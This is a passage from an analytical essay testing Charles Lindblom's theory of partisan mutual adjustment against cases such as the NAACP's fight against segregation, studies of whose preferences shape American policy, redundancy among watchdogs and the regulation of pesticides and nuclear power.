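The case also shows that a group can care intensely about an issue and have little bargaining power, though Lindblom's hypotheses conflate the two. Black parents presumably cared about their children's schooling at least as intensely as white parents cared about segregation. But what a group can get in return for its consent depends on how much trouble it can cause by withholding it, and people who can't vote threaten few political careers. Mass protest later changed this, from the Montgomery bus boycott of 1955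 to the Birmingham marches of 1963. Lindblom could point out that the protesters made their frustration plain and that others then made concessions, as his hypothesis predicts. Still, the protesters had to risk jail and sometimes death for attention that other citizens could get by voting.

### What the NAACP could and could not do

Black southerners had a watchdog throughout this period. The National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), founded in 1909, had branches across the country, a lobbyist in Washington and excellent lawyers. It almost certainly noticed the threat. It also had some access to government, since its officers could meet presidents and testify to Congress.

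The NAACP lacked political weight. Poll taxes, literacy tests and party primaries closed to Black voters had kept most Black southerners from voting since around 1900, and in 1940 only about 3% of those of voting age were registered. The NAACP campaigned for decades for a federal law against lynching. The House of Representatives passed such a bill in 1922, 1937 and 1940, and southern senators stopped it each time. According to Walter White, who led the organisation, President Franklin Roosevelt said that if he supported the bill, southerners in Congress would block the rest of his programme. Roosevelt deferred to them because they could hurt him, which is an example of what Lindblom called deferential adjustment.

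Opponents could also attack the watchdog. In 1956 Alabama obtained a court order that barred the NAACP from operating in the state, and the organisation could not resume work there until 1964. Lindblom's list of ways partisans adjust to one another includes crippling a rival, so his theory covers this tactic. But it is hard to see how crippling a watchdog helps a society give all its values due weight.

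A judge has to rule on a properly presented claim however few votes the plaintiff can deliver, so the NAACP's legal skill helped it more in court than in Congress. Its lawyers won a Supreme Court ruling against the white primary in 1944, and then *Brown*. The Court had suggested a reason for this role in a footnote to *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938), where it wrote that prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" may disable the political processes that normally protect them. In Lindblom's terms, judges may need to examine a decision more closely when bargaining has given some group almost no weight.

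But winning in court was not enough. Gerald Rosenberg showed in *The Hollow Hope* (1991) that ten years after *Brown*, only about 1% of Black children in the eleven states of the old Confederacy attended school with white children. The share rose to about 32% by 1968 and about 91% by 1972, after Congress had authorised federal agencies to withhold money from segregated districts and the Justice Department to sue them. The Supreme Court also stopped tolerating delay in 1968, so the increase was not all due to Congress. In Mississippi, Black voter registration rose from under 7% to nearly 60% within about two years of the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

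For about half a century, having a watchdog brought Black southerners very little protection from segregation. The NAACP kept the issue alive and prepared the cases, which mattered a great deal once judges were willing to listen. But a national rule with national money behind it integrated the schools, and decades of adjustment among states, parties and school boards had not produced that rule. This weakens the possible defence of Lindblom that mutual adjustment worked in the end because the courts attended to what Congress had neglected. Central authority was no guarantee either, because the same national government had tolerated segregation since the 1890s.

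### Etzioni's objection

The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *Mixed-Scanning* (1967) that partisans always differ in power, so the decisions they reach by bargaining will reflect the interests of the most powerful and give too little weight to the demands of the poor and the politically unorganised.

In his weighting hypothesis, Lindblom expected policy to reflect how many people hold a value and how strongly they hold it. If Etzioni was right, policy also reflects their money, status and organisation, and nothing in the bargaining corrects for that. Lindblom's point that there is no formula for the right weights doesn't help much here. We may not know the right weight for a poor family's interest in its home, but we have good reason to doubt a weight that would have been higher if the family had been rich.

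As an alternative, Etzioni proposed mixed scanning, which *Mixed Scanning Model of Decision Making in Organizations* (Etzioni, 2016) defines as combining fundamental decisions at a higher level with incremental ones that prepare for them or work them out. For example, a government might decide to end school segregation and leave the bus routes to local boards. But his objection also applies to his own scheme, since powerful partisans will try to influence a government's fundamental decisions too.

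Lindblom came to accept much of the diagnosis. In a passage from 1976 that Manley quotes, he and Robert Dahl wrote that governments "respond more to the better-off than to the worse-off" and so help to keep the worse-off politically ineffective. (They singled out business as especially privileged.)

### Whose preferences become policy

Gilens and Page's *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014) is the best-known attempt to measure political weight in the United States. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups and industries supported or opposed the change, and whether the government adopted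 it within four years.

The preferences of median-income citizens, the preferences of the affluent and the positions of interest groups each predicted policy when considered alone. But when Gilens and Page put all three into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others fixed, the coefficient for median-income citizens fell from 0.64 to 0.03. The coefficients for the affluent and for interest groups stayed high, at 0.76 and 0.56. A proposal with 20% support among the affluent had about an 18% chance of adoption, compared with 45% for one with 80% support. The chance was about 30% regardless of how many median-income citizens supported the proposal.

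Lindblom had said that a small set of active groups could produce satisfactory weights if its values matched those of the wider public. Gilens and Page found a correlation of only 0.04 between the positions of interest groups and the preferences of median-income citizens. For groups with a mass membership it was 0.12, and for business groups it was slightly negative, at −0.10. Lindblom might answer that polls count the indifferent along with the passionate, while groups speak for people who care. Gun owners' organisations, for example, oppose what the average American wants, but their members feel strongly. That is a fair reply, but it would be more persuasive if the rest of the group system reflected who cares most. The evidence on who organises suggests that it often reflects who can pay.

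Newspapers reported the study as proof that the United States is an oligarchy, a word Gilens and Page did not use for their findings. Several political scientists then reexamined the data.

Bashir (2015) objected that median-income and affluent Americans agree too often for Gilens and Page's method to separate their influence. The two groups' preferences correlated at 0.94, or 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. Bashir simulated data in which median-income citizens had more than half as much influence as the affluent. In over 20% of the trials, the method estimated that median-income citizens had practically no influence.

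He also found that the two groups took opposite sides on only 185 questions, and that median-income Americans got the outcome they wanted on 47% of them. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien (2017), in *When Do the Rich Win?*, reported the same split from the same data, with the affluent winning 53% of the time. This makes it hard to maintain that the middle loses whenever it disagrees with the affluent. But a near-even split doesn't prove equal influence. American policy usually stays as it is, and Bashir noted that when the two groups disagreed, the middle was more likely to want no change. The middle may therefore have got what it wanted on some questions without influencing policy.

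Enns, in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015), argued that middle-income voters can do well even if politicians ignore them. If 72% of middle-income voters and 60% of affluent voters wanted more money for schools, while 52% and 40% wanted a higher minimum wage, the groups would differ by twelve points on each proposal. A politician who listened to either group would still start with the schools. In the real data, the two groups' preferences correlated at 0.68 even on questions where they were more than ten points apart.

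Gilens, in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"*, replied that affluent people were twice as likely as middle-income people to get the policies they strongly favoured. Enns (2015), in *Reconsidering the Middle*, answered that this comparison used 5.1% of the data, and that equal treatment would have changed about 20 outcomes in over two decades. Even 20 outcomes could matter a great deal if they included major tax laws.

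The exchange shows that an interest can survive because someone more powerful happens to share it. Lindblom would be content with that, since he cared whether values get attention, not who attends to them. But this protection ends when the powerful change their minds, and the people who depended on it may have no weight of their own.

### The poor, and a statistical trap

Median-income Americans are not the people Etzioni was most worried about. In earlier work, Gilens compared the affluent with people at the 10th income percentile. Because the two groups often wanted the same things, he looked only at the 723 questions on which they differed by more than ten percentage points. On those questions, support among the poor seemed to make no difference to what the government did.

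*How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns 2026) showed that choosing the questions in this way can create the result. The affluent liked some of the 723 proposals more than the poor did, and the poor liked the rest more. Within each set, a proposal was more likely to pass when more of the poor supported it. But the proposals that the affluent preferred tended to have low support among the poor, and at any given level of that support they passed more often than the others. When Gilens pooled the two sets, the many proposals that passed with little support among the poor cancelled out the upward trend, an effect known as Simpson's paradox.

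Enns checked the explanation by simulating policies on which both groups had exactly equal influence. The method produced coefficients of 0.49 for the affluent and −0.01 for the poor, nearly the same as the 0.46 and 0.02 that Gilens found in the real data.

This doesn't establish that the poor have influence. Enns also simulated cases in which only one of the groups mattered, and even after he removed the paradox, both groups appeared to have about the same influence. We therefore can't tell from the data which group policy follows. The data also contain no good measure of the very rich, who may have more influence than a household earning $146,000 a year.

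Studies with other designs also disagree. According to Enns, Larry Bartels found that senators responded unequally to rich and poor constituents but could not rule out equal responsiveness in the House, and two later researchers with much larger samples found no inequality in the Senate either. Brunner, Ross and Washington (2013) could test representation unusually directly because Californians vote on many policies in referendums. They compared state legislators' votes on 77 issues with the votes of the richest and poorest neighbourhoods on the same proposals, and did not find that poorer people were less well represented.

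There is more agreement about interest groups. Enns rejects Gilens and Page's conclusion about citizens, but like them he found that business groups had about twice the influence of mass-membership groups. When he treated the public as a single body, both public opinion and interest groups predicted policy, with coefficients of 2.37 for business groups and 1.11 for mass-membership groups. Gilens and Page's coefficients were 0.43 and 0.24, on a different scale.

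Gilens and Page attributed this advantage to the number of groups. An average business group had about as much influence as an average mass-membership group, but roughly twice as many business groups took part in each issue. Bashir pointed out that the count depends partly on which groups the researchers chose to include. If Gilens and Page are right, the question of weight overlaps with the question of who organises, because interests with few watchdogs lose partly for lack of numbers, even when each watchdog is as effective as its rivals.

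### Lobbying Congress and commenting on rules

Money seems to explain rather little about which side wins lobbying disputes in Congress. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues took a random sample of 98 issues on which lobbyists were active in Washington and followed them for four years. They measured each side's resources, including campaign contributions, lobbying budgets and members. According to Gilens and Page's summary of the results, the side with more resources had only a modest tendency to win.

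Part of the explanation is that lobbyists work in coalitions, and a poor group often finds itself on the same side as a rich one. This favors Lindblom, who expected such alliances to give weight to shared interests. The rest of the explanation is less favorable to him. Baumgartner and colleagues argued that existing policy already reflects earlier contests, so a wealthy group that won long ago needs only to keep what it has. Their sample also included only issues that somebody was lobbying on, so it left out interests too weak to get on the agenda.

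In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee studied more than 30 federal agency rules from 1994 to 2001 and almost 1,700 public comments on them. They recorded whether each commenter wanted more or less regulation, then compared the proposed rule with the final one. Agencies tended to change rules in the direction business commenters asked for, but did not appear to do so for other commenters. This pattern was stronger when a larger share of the comments came from business.

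Business comments may have been better informed, which would have given officials a good reason to follow them. Comments are also an imperfect record of influence, as Fan and Yao's study showed. A firm that shaped a rule before publication may have had nothing left to ask for. Yackee and Yackee's results would not include that success, so they could understate business influence as easily as overstate it.

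The difference between Congress and the agencies may depend on how many people are watching. Gilens and Page cite the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider's suggestion that business groups do best against ordinary citizens when a conflict is narrow and attracts little notice. The 98 congressional issues had active lobbyists, and the 1,779 survey questions were prominent enough for pollsters to ask about, while Yackee and Yackee deliberately studied more routine rules. Together the studies fit Schattschneider's suggestion, though they are not similar enough to prove it. That is awkward for Lindblom, because officials are most likely to leave a neglected interest to its watchdog when the decision seems routine.

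### Blocking and repairing

A watchdog needs much less weight to stop a new policy than to change an old one. In Gilens and Page's data, proposals with strong support from both the affluent and interest groups failed 44% of the time. When 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened in only about 43% of cases. Groups seem to put most of their effort into opposing change. At least one of the recorded groups took a position on 1,357 proposals. Most of the groups involved opposed the change in 55% of these cases and favoured it in 36%.

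The inertia of American government helps a watchdog that anticipates harm and can try to block the proposal, but it hinders one that seeks redress, because redress usually requires a new law, rule or budget. Homeowners who hear about the road in time may save their street with a modest campaign. If they organise after construction has begun, they will need far more support to get even decent compensation.

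Lindblom relied heavily on redress, as with his churchmen. Small steps make repairs easier to design, but each repair is a change of policy that somebody can block. The NAACP faced this problem for most of its first half-century. Segregation was already the law in the South when the organisation began, so its opponents only had to prevent change, and a minority of senators could do that.

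## Whether defenders notice in time, or leave the task to one another

A watchdog needs less influence to stop a road than to win compensation for it, but it can stop the road only if it learns of the plan before construction starts. In Lindblom's highway example, the churchmen act years later, after attendance has fallen, and he thought that was soon enough.

### Harm that appears late

Redress works when people can see the damage, can find a remedy, and still have something left to save. Finding a remedy often means tracing the cause. The churchmen didn't have to, but people who drink from a contaminated well will keep getting ill until somebody suspects the water. Anticipation can come before any damage, but it requires somebody who can predict a proposal's effects, and the people best able to do that are often the ones making the proposal.

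*Thinking Big, Thinking Small, and Not Thinking at All* (1979), by Robert Goodin and Ilmar Waldner, attacks Lindblom's reliance on small steps. Officials who correct policy as results come in learn the wrong lesson if the harm appears only after a long delay, or only once the combined changes pass some threshold. An official who has taken ten small steps without visible harm may conclude that an eleventh is safe. To foresee the harm, he would need a theory of what causes it, but Lindblom recommended small steps partly because they let officials manage without much theory.

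*Averting Catastrophe* (Morone and Woodhouse, 1988), a study of how the United States regulated five hazardous technologies, gives a good example from American orchards. Farmers began using inorganic insecticides, many of them based on arsenic, in the 1860s. Some people worried almost at once about the soil, and a few early tests supported them, but reassuring tests got more publicity. Harvests improved immediately, so the practice spread. By the 1920s some orchard soils contained 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural level, and newly planted trees struggled to survive.

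Farmers had organisations, influence in Congress and an obvious interest in their own soil, and some had seen the danger. The evidence that would have persuaded the rest came about fifty years late. A central body would have seen the same misleading tests and might have made the same mistake, but it could have paid for long trials that no single farmer had reason to fund.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, argues that the benefits of new technology tend to be immediate and to go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be unexpected, delayed and spread over everybody. The article builds on a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology. Early on, people know too little about a technology's dangers to control it. Later they know enough, but by then others have invested in it and will resist controls. So as a threat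 becomes easier for a watchdog to notice, it also becomes harder to counter.

The dilemma is real but not hopeless, because new technologies often do harm in familiar ways. Someone who knows what soot does to lungs can worry about a new engine's exhaust without understanding the engine. The article argues that most of the big successes in controlling environmental risks since the 1970s involved familiar harms, and that control usually came late. Americans put millions of dirty cars on the road before they began to clean them up. Such a delay is tolerable only if nothing collapses and no damage becomes irreversible in the meantime.

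### Alarms and patrols

In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) distinguished two ways for legislators to find out that something has gone wrong. In a "police patrol", legislators look for trouble themselves by examining a sample of what agencies do. With "fire alarms", they set up rules that let affected people see what an agency is doing, take part in its proceedings, sue it or complain to Congress, and then wait to hear from someone.

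Many observers had accused Congress of neglecting its duty to supervise agencies. McCubbins and Schwartz replied that Congress had sensibly chosen alarms over patrols. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time examining decisions that have hurt nobody, and they still miss some that have. A legislator who answers a complaint helps a grateful constituent, while the complainants, the agencies and the courts do much of the work of finding the problem.

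This is Lindblom's watchdog claim from the point of view of the legislators who rely on the watchdogs. It improves on the claim by showing that a central body can make watchdogs more alert if it gives them information and a right to be heard. But it is not clear how reliably legislators respond. MacDonald and McGrath (2016) note that congressional committees spend considerable resources monitoring agencies, often after a dissatisfied group has complained. Hall and Miler (2008) note that researchers knew far more about the rules that make alarms possible than about when individual legislators decide to step in.

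Some harms set off no alarm because the victims don't know about them, or know that they are ill but not why. Some risks also set off no alarm because nobody has been hurt yet. If a regulator lets power stations go without a backup cooling pump, nobody has anything to complain about unless the main pump fails, in which case the accident is the first alarm. A patrol is much better suited to this sort of risk because an inspector can see that a pump is missing, just as evaluators can test an AI model for dangerous abilities before anyone has misused it.

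Patrols and alarms can also support each other. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, a committee from several federal agencies picks out the chemicals in use that most urgently need testing, and the EPA has a year to respond. Morone and Woodhouse report that by mid-1980 the EPA had proposed responses for only four of the 33 chemicals whose deadlines had passed. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, a court ordered the agency to produce a plan, and by late 1983 the EPA had caught up. No outside group could easily have picked the suspicious chemicals out of a list of some 60,000, but once the government's experts had done so, an outside group made the government act on their findings.

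### One watchdog or four

Bergson feared that an official who relies on other watchdogs would be disappointed. How often this happens depends on how many watchdogs there are, how much they have in common, and how much each relies on the others. A simple model with invented numbers shows how much these factors matter.

If an alert watchdog misses 30% of the threats to an interest, four such watchdogs whose failures are independent will all miss a given threat with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. On these assumptions, missed threats pose little problem for Lindblom's claim.

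Now suppose that one threat in ten falls into a blind spot that all four share, perhaps because they all read the same reports. The chance that all four miss a threat becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0081, or about 0.107. This is still much better than relying on one of them, but it is thirteen times as high as before, and adding a hundred more watchdogs with the same blind spot would hardly help. The NASA paper *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy* states that, in general, no amount of redundancy can push the overall failure rate below the rate of failures with a common cause. Adding one watchdog who reads different reports would help far more. If she also missed 30% of threats, but independently of the others, the chance that all five miss a threat would fall to about 0.032.

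It can be hard to tell from outside whether two watchdogs are independent. *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent* (2026) describes two computer programs that checked published figures drawn from a satellite catalogue. The programs used different languages and data structures, and they agreed on all seven figures. Three were wrong, one by a factor of more than four, because both programs relied on the same misreading of the catalogue's status codes. Similarly, the EPA, the states and the public interest groups may all be working from numbers that the industry supplied, even though they look like separate checks on a factory's emissions.

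Watchdogs may also relax because they know others are watching. If each of the four comes to miss 75% of threats, the chance that all four miss a given threat is 0.75⁴, or about 32%, so the public would be slightly better off with one alert watchdog that misses 30%. Four watchdogs do worse than one only if the individual miss rate rises from 30% to more than 74%, but a smaller rise still makes having four a good deal less useful. At a miss rate of 50%, all four would miss about 6% of threats, compared with less than 1% at 30%.

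The calculation should also include the official who makes the decision, and I think Bergson's doubt is most damaging when applied to him. If the official and one outside group each miss 30% of threats independently, together they miss 9%. If the official stops looking because Lindblom has told him that somebody else will, they miss 30% again. Lindblom would answer that an official who looks out for everything does his main job badly. That is true if he has to track effects on church attendance, but a highway department can easily count the houses in the path of a road.

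### Waiting for somebody else to act

A threat can go unanswered even when defenders notice it, if each expects somebody else to deal with it. *Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann 1985) models this problem as a game in which *n* players decide at the same time, without talking to each other, whether to act. Every player receives a benefit *b* if at least one of them acts, and anyone who acts bears a smaller cost *c*. A lone player would therefore always act, but in a group each would rather somebody else did.

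If all the players behave alike, each waits with some probability *q*. A player is indifferent between acting and waiting when the certain loss from acting, *c*, equals the expected loss from waiting, which is *b* multiplied by the chance that the other *n* − 1 players all wait. So *c* = *b* × *q*^(*n*−1), which gives *q* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The chance that nobody acts is *q*^*n*, or (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

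Suppose the burden of acting is a fifth of the benefit each player gets when someone acts. With two players, each waits 20% of the time, and nobody acts 4% of the time. With five, each waits about 67% of the time, and nobody acts about 13% of the time. The chance that nobody acts approaches 20% as the group grows. *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* (Bergstrom, 2012) showed that larger groups fail more often even when only one of several volunteers has to do the job.

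According to *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), experiments confirm that individuals volunteer less as the group grows, but they typically do not find that the group as a whole fails more often. John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 bystander experiment fits this pattern. They let students overhear what sounded like another student having a seizure. Of those who believed nobody else could hear, 85% went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 31% of those who believed four others were listening. If five people had really been listening, each with an independent 31% chance of helping, nobody would have helped about 16% of the time, almost the same as the 15% failure rate for a lone listener.

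Organised watchdogs should do better than these bystanders because they can talk to one another. Diekmann (1993) noted that the game also has equilibria in which one particular player acts and the others wait, though players usually can't reach them without coordination. Environmental groups can agree that one will follow pesticides and another power stations. Lindblom's specialists might not even need an agreement, since everybody expects the churches to worry about church attendance. An interest is more likely to go undefended when it is a minor concern of several groups and the main concern of none. Each group can see that the others are able to act, and none would be embarrassed if nobody did.

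### Redundancy and its costs

The best general argument for having several watchdogs comes from the political scientist Martin Landau. His essay *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) begins with an airliner that landed safely despite a faulty rudder, because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the plane. Landau thought that overlap between agencies made government more reliable in the same way, though administrative reformers at the time regarded it as waste. He drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had shown how to build a dependable system from undependable parts. In a passage quoted in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable?* (2022), Landau wrote that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability".

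Landau also argued that an organisation with the minimum number of parts could not detect its own errors. Acquisition Talk, a blog on military procurement, gives the example of rocket launches. The American defence department was paying United Launch Alliance more than $400 million for an average launch, and it had no good way of knowing this was too much until SpaceX offered launches for under $100 million. Central decision-making has the same weakness when one body makes all the estimates and there are no others to compare them with.

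The political scientist Scott Sagan gave the opposing case in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004). After September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear facilities, and Sagan warned that this might make the facilities less secure. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* quotes his reasons at length. An extra component can disable the others, as when a burning engine destroys an aircraft whose remaining engines were working. Boeing put two engines on its 777 partly because its analysis suggested that more would increase the risk of a serious accident. An extra guard may be a traitor. People, unlike mechanical parts, also slacken when they know that others are on duty.

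Sagan's remaining reason was that people take more risks when they believe they have a backup. The night before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal in a booster rocket joint from working. Four senior managers at the rocket's manufacturer supported a delay until an official reminded them that the joint had a second seal. The cold disabled both seals. Policymakers could make the same mistake by approving a bolder plan because they trust somebody to object to anything dangerous in it.

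Nobody has the numbers needed to determine how serious these problems are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, examined Sagan's example of slackening guards. Bunn first assumed that a single guard is 75% effective and that each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Two guards together are then about 84% effective, five are about 56% effective, and six are useless. Bunn then assumed instead that each new guard reduces the others' effectiveness by 15% of its current level. In that case, five guards are about 92% effective, and adding more does only slight harm. If the reduction is 5%, a large force is almost perfect.

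Bunn also suggested that guards might be braver in larger groups. Guards at some American nuclear plants had told interviewers that they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they expected to be hopelessly outgunned. Watchdogs may behave the same way, since a small group is more likely to take on an industry if it has allies. Bunn wanted to settle the matter with data from mock attacks on nuclear facilities. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) later simulated a growing guard force and found support for two of Sagan's three mechanisms. However, a simulation can't supply the missing data from mock attacks.

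It isn't always clear why reviewers missed an error. NASA's Genesis spacecraft crashed in 2004, apparently because somebody had installed its switches upside down, even though more than 100 people had reviewed it. Norman, in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), suspected that each reviewer had been less careful because there were so many others. But a hundred careful reviewers would also have missed the error if they had all trusted the same faulty drawing. Making each reviewer personally responsible would address carelessness, but reviewers who all rely on the same faulty drawing need a different source of information.

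### Five hazardous technologies

Morone and Woodhouse's book comes closest to testing Lindblom's ideas on dangers of this kind. Both had worked for him at Yale, and they dedicated the book to him. They wanted to know why toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering, threats to the ozone layer and the greenhouse effect had produced no catastrophe in the United States by 1988, despite many warnings. They had expected to find that regulators had done their job badly, but they found what they called a "surprisingly intelligent process".

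The case on toxic chemicals includes a history of pesticides in which many people acted as watchdogs. Beekeepers noticed their bees dying soon after farmers began spraying in the 1870s. Orchard owners took the complaint seriously because they needed the bees for pollination, and by the 1890s most sprayed only after their trees had finished blossoming. This is a very good example of what Lindblom described. The people who ate the fruit waited much longer for protection. Someone suggested in 1887 that small doses of arsenic might cause chronic illness, but Boston's health department did not begin seizing contaminated fruit until 1919. After a British family fell ill in 1925, British newspapers published nearly a thousand articles, editorials and cartoons about American apples, and the British government threatened an embargo. American growers then cleaned up their exports, but fruit sold at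 home stayed more contaminated because the farm lobby was strong in Congress.

Later alarms also tended to come from people or animals that the chemicals had already harmed. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* drew public attention to the damage from DDT in 1962, nearly twenty years after the insecticide came into use. In 1974 the EPA approved the pesticide leptophos despite evidence that it damaged nerves, and withdrew its approval only after workers at a Texas factory developed severe nervous disorders. In 1975 workers making the pesticide kepone in Virginia turned out to have brain and liver damage. Their employer had been illegally discharging chemicals into the James River for three years. These alarms protected other people, but only after the workers had been harmed.

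Nuclear power developed very differently. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, set up a committee of outside scientists to judge whether its planned reactors would endanger the public. The committee refused to allow a large test reactor near Chicago, and the commission built it in the Idaho desert. When another laboratory wanted to build close to Schenectady, New York, its scientists answered the committee's concerns by enclosing the reactor in a gas-tight steel sphere. This all happened before there was a commercial nuclear industry or much of a movement against one. When reactors grew so large in the 1960s that a containment building might not hold after a meltdown, the commission put more effort into preventing meltdowns.

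Here a central body anticipated the dangers, with few outside watchdogs, and this seems to have worked. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, people living within fifty miles received an average dose of less than 1% of a year's natural background radiation. But Morone and Woodhouse left out military technology, where the same commission had a far worse record. It tested nuclear weapons in the open air in Nevada and reassured people living downwind, whom Congress began to compensate in 1990. The worst civilian accident, at Chernobyl, also occurred under a highly centralised government. *Social Control of Technological Risks* puts the expected death toll at about 4,000 and blames a dangerous design, poor training and reckless operation. Soviet citizens had no independent groups to challenge any of these.

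Scientists raised the alarm in the other three cases. In 1974, biologists warned about recombinant DNA, the splicing of genes from one organism into another, about two years after the first experiments and before anyone had been harmed. The National Institutes of Health issued safety rules in 1976. The Christian Science Monitor's review of the book, *Handbook of ways to cope with technological risks*, notes that the public controversy faded once scientists had agreed on the risks and how to limit them.

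The danger to the ozone layer took longer to notice. Companies had been making chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, for more than forty years when two chemists reported in 1974 that the gases might destroy ozone. James Lovelock, who had measured them in the air over the Atlantic, had judged them harmless in 1973. Scientists warned of the greenhouse effect decades before they expected serious harm, so late notice was hardly the problem. Morone and Woodhouse doubted that governments could deal with a risk that arises from so much of ordinary life. Global annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990.

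These scientists may not have been watchdogs in Lindblom's sense. The chemists who discovered the threat to ozone were trying to find out what happened to a gas, and protecting people from skin cancer was not their job. If they had chosen another topic, the discovery might have come years later. Free inquiry and the governments that paid for much of it both deserve some of the credit.

Morone and Woodhouse credited five strategies: protecting against the worst outcomes, erring on the side of caution, testing in advance, setting priorities and learning from mistakes. Only learning from mistakes closely resembles Lindblom's redress. The others require someone to look ahead, and regulators did much of that work under laws that outside groups had often demanded. The regulators were overstretched, as Lindblom would have predicted. In 1984 the EPA received about 1,250 notices of new chemicals and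 had little more than a month of one employee's time for each. It had rejected fewer than 0.4% of them outright.

The absence of catastrophe is also less impressive than it sounds. Morone and Woodhouse admitted that luck might explain part of it, that the environment had been more resilient than anyone could reasonably have expected, and that cancers can take twenty or thirty years to appear. They set out to study threats that could kill thousands of people a year, and asbestos meets that standard. British factory inspectors reported its dangers in 1898, but the American government first limited workers' exposure in the early 1970s. Mesothelioma, a cancer usually caused by asbestos, was still killing about 2,500 Americans a year in the early 2000s. The deaths came one at a time, decades after the exposure, so Americans never experienced them as a disaster.

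Benoît and Dubra (2007), in *The Problem of Prevention*, argue that when people don't understand a risk well, a run of good experience may lead them to underestimate it and spend too little on prevention. A watchdog that prevents a disaster has no damage to show its donors, and after enough quiet years they may reasonably question what their money achieves.

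## Lindblom's reply in 1979: whether central decision would do better

Lindblom answered twenty years of criticism in *Still Muddling, Not Yet Through* (1979), which also appeared in Public Administration Review. He still thought that people who wanted better policy should usually practise incrementalism more skilfully instead of giving it up. He also defended partisan mutual adjustment, but made a larger concession about it than he ever had before.

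### Three objections

The most obvious objection to mutual adjustment is that it leaves some interests out. Lindblom granted this but replied that it counts against mutual adjustment only if central decision would represent more of them.

This is a good reply to anyone who wants to hand the decision to a planner, but not to the owners of the forty homes in the path of the road. If nobody defends those owners, Lindblom gave bad advice when he said officials could neglect their interests, even if a planner would have overlooked the homes too. He also put the burden of proof on his critics, although he had no figures for how many interests either system leaves out.

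Critics also complained that participants in mutual adjustment share the same dominant values. A union and a manufacturer may fight hard over wages while both assume that the manufacturer will decide where to build its next factory. Adding more participants who share that assumption won't bring it into question.

Lindblom conceded much of this. He thought groups do compete on ordinary policy questions, though lopsidedly. But he wrote that pluralism is "weak to the point of invisibility" on what he called grand issues. These concern the basic structure of political and economic life, such as the distribution of wealth and political power and the prerogatives of corporations. He cited Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who had argued in the early 1960s that powerful people can keep an issue from reaching the agenda.

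The remaining objection was that mutual adjustment gives too many participants a veto, so policy hardly changes. Lindblom answered that vetoes come from particular rules, which a society could change while keeping mutual adjustment. With fewer vetoes, small changes could come more often. Manley reports that Lindblom and Dahl had said something similar in 1976: they thought incrementalism was a sensible adaptation to a society in which change is slow, not the cause of the slowness.

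But without vetoes a weak watchdog would find it harder to stop a harmful proposal. It is also unclear who would remove the vetoes, since people with a veto can often use it to keep the veto. The southern senators who stopped the anti-lynching bills had no reason to give up the rules that let them do so. The distribution of political power is a grand issue, so Lindblom's concession suggests that few groups would press for the change.

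### The privileged position of business

The concession came from *Politics and Markets* (1977), in which Lindblom argued that business is more than another interest group. In a market economy, private firms decide how much to invest, where to build and whom to hire. A government can forbid a firm to do many things, but it can't easily order one to open a factory. If firms don't invest, people lose their jobs and blame the government. Officials therefore have a strong reason to give business what it needs, even without lobbying or bribes.

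A 1978 review in The New York Review of Books describes three kinds of power that Lindblom attributed to business. Managers make choices of great public importance, such as closing a plant, that consumers control only loosely. They can also obtain subsidies, tariffs and tax rebates by threatening to perform badly without them. Finally, they spend far more on politics than unions or anyone else, including on advertisements that promote free enterprise in general. (Mobil Oil thought the book important enough to pay for an advertisement in the New York Times attacking it.)

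In *Politics is no Match for Business*, the political scientist Hans Blokland gives the example of Tesla's car factory in Germany, which several German states wanted. Brandenburg got it, and its economy minister said the state now had a unique chance to catch up with Bavaria. In Mecklenburg-Vorpommern, which lost, a former economy minister and the premier disagreed publicly about whether she had been involved in the failed talks. A politician who has to explain why a factory went elsewhere will notice what Tesla wants even without a campaign donation.

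This argument leads to the concession in two ways. Officials avoid questions that would alarm investors, so a group that raises one struggles to be heard. And if business messages shape what citizens want, many people will never see corporate power as a threat to their interests. Those interests lack a watchdog because hardly anyone recognises them, which is a more basic problem than being outspent.

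The part about citizens' beliefs is harder to test. Most Americans may support private enterprise because business has persuaded them, or because they have compared it with the alternatives and prefer it. Manley, writing from the left, thought that even Lindblom gave too much weight to public opinion, since neither major party had ever offered Americans a choice between capitalism and socialism.

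The line between ordinary and grand issues is also less clear than Lindblom's argument requires. A limit on solvent fumes from furniture factories is an ordinary issue. But if the manufacturers say they will move to another state, officials must weigh the fumes against jobs and tax revenue, and the manufacturers' power over investment, which is a grand issue, may decide the outcome. Business doesn't always win such contests, and according to the review, Lindblom never said it did. Still, the imbalance he admitted in ordinary politics comes partly from the grand issues that nobody contests.

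### Whether he had changed his mind

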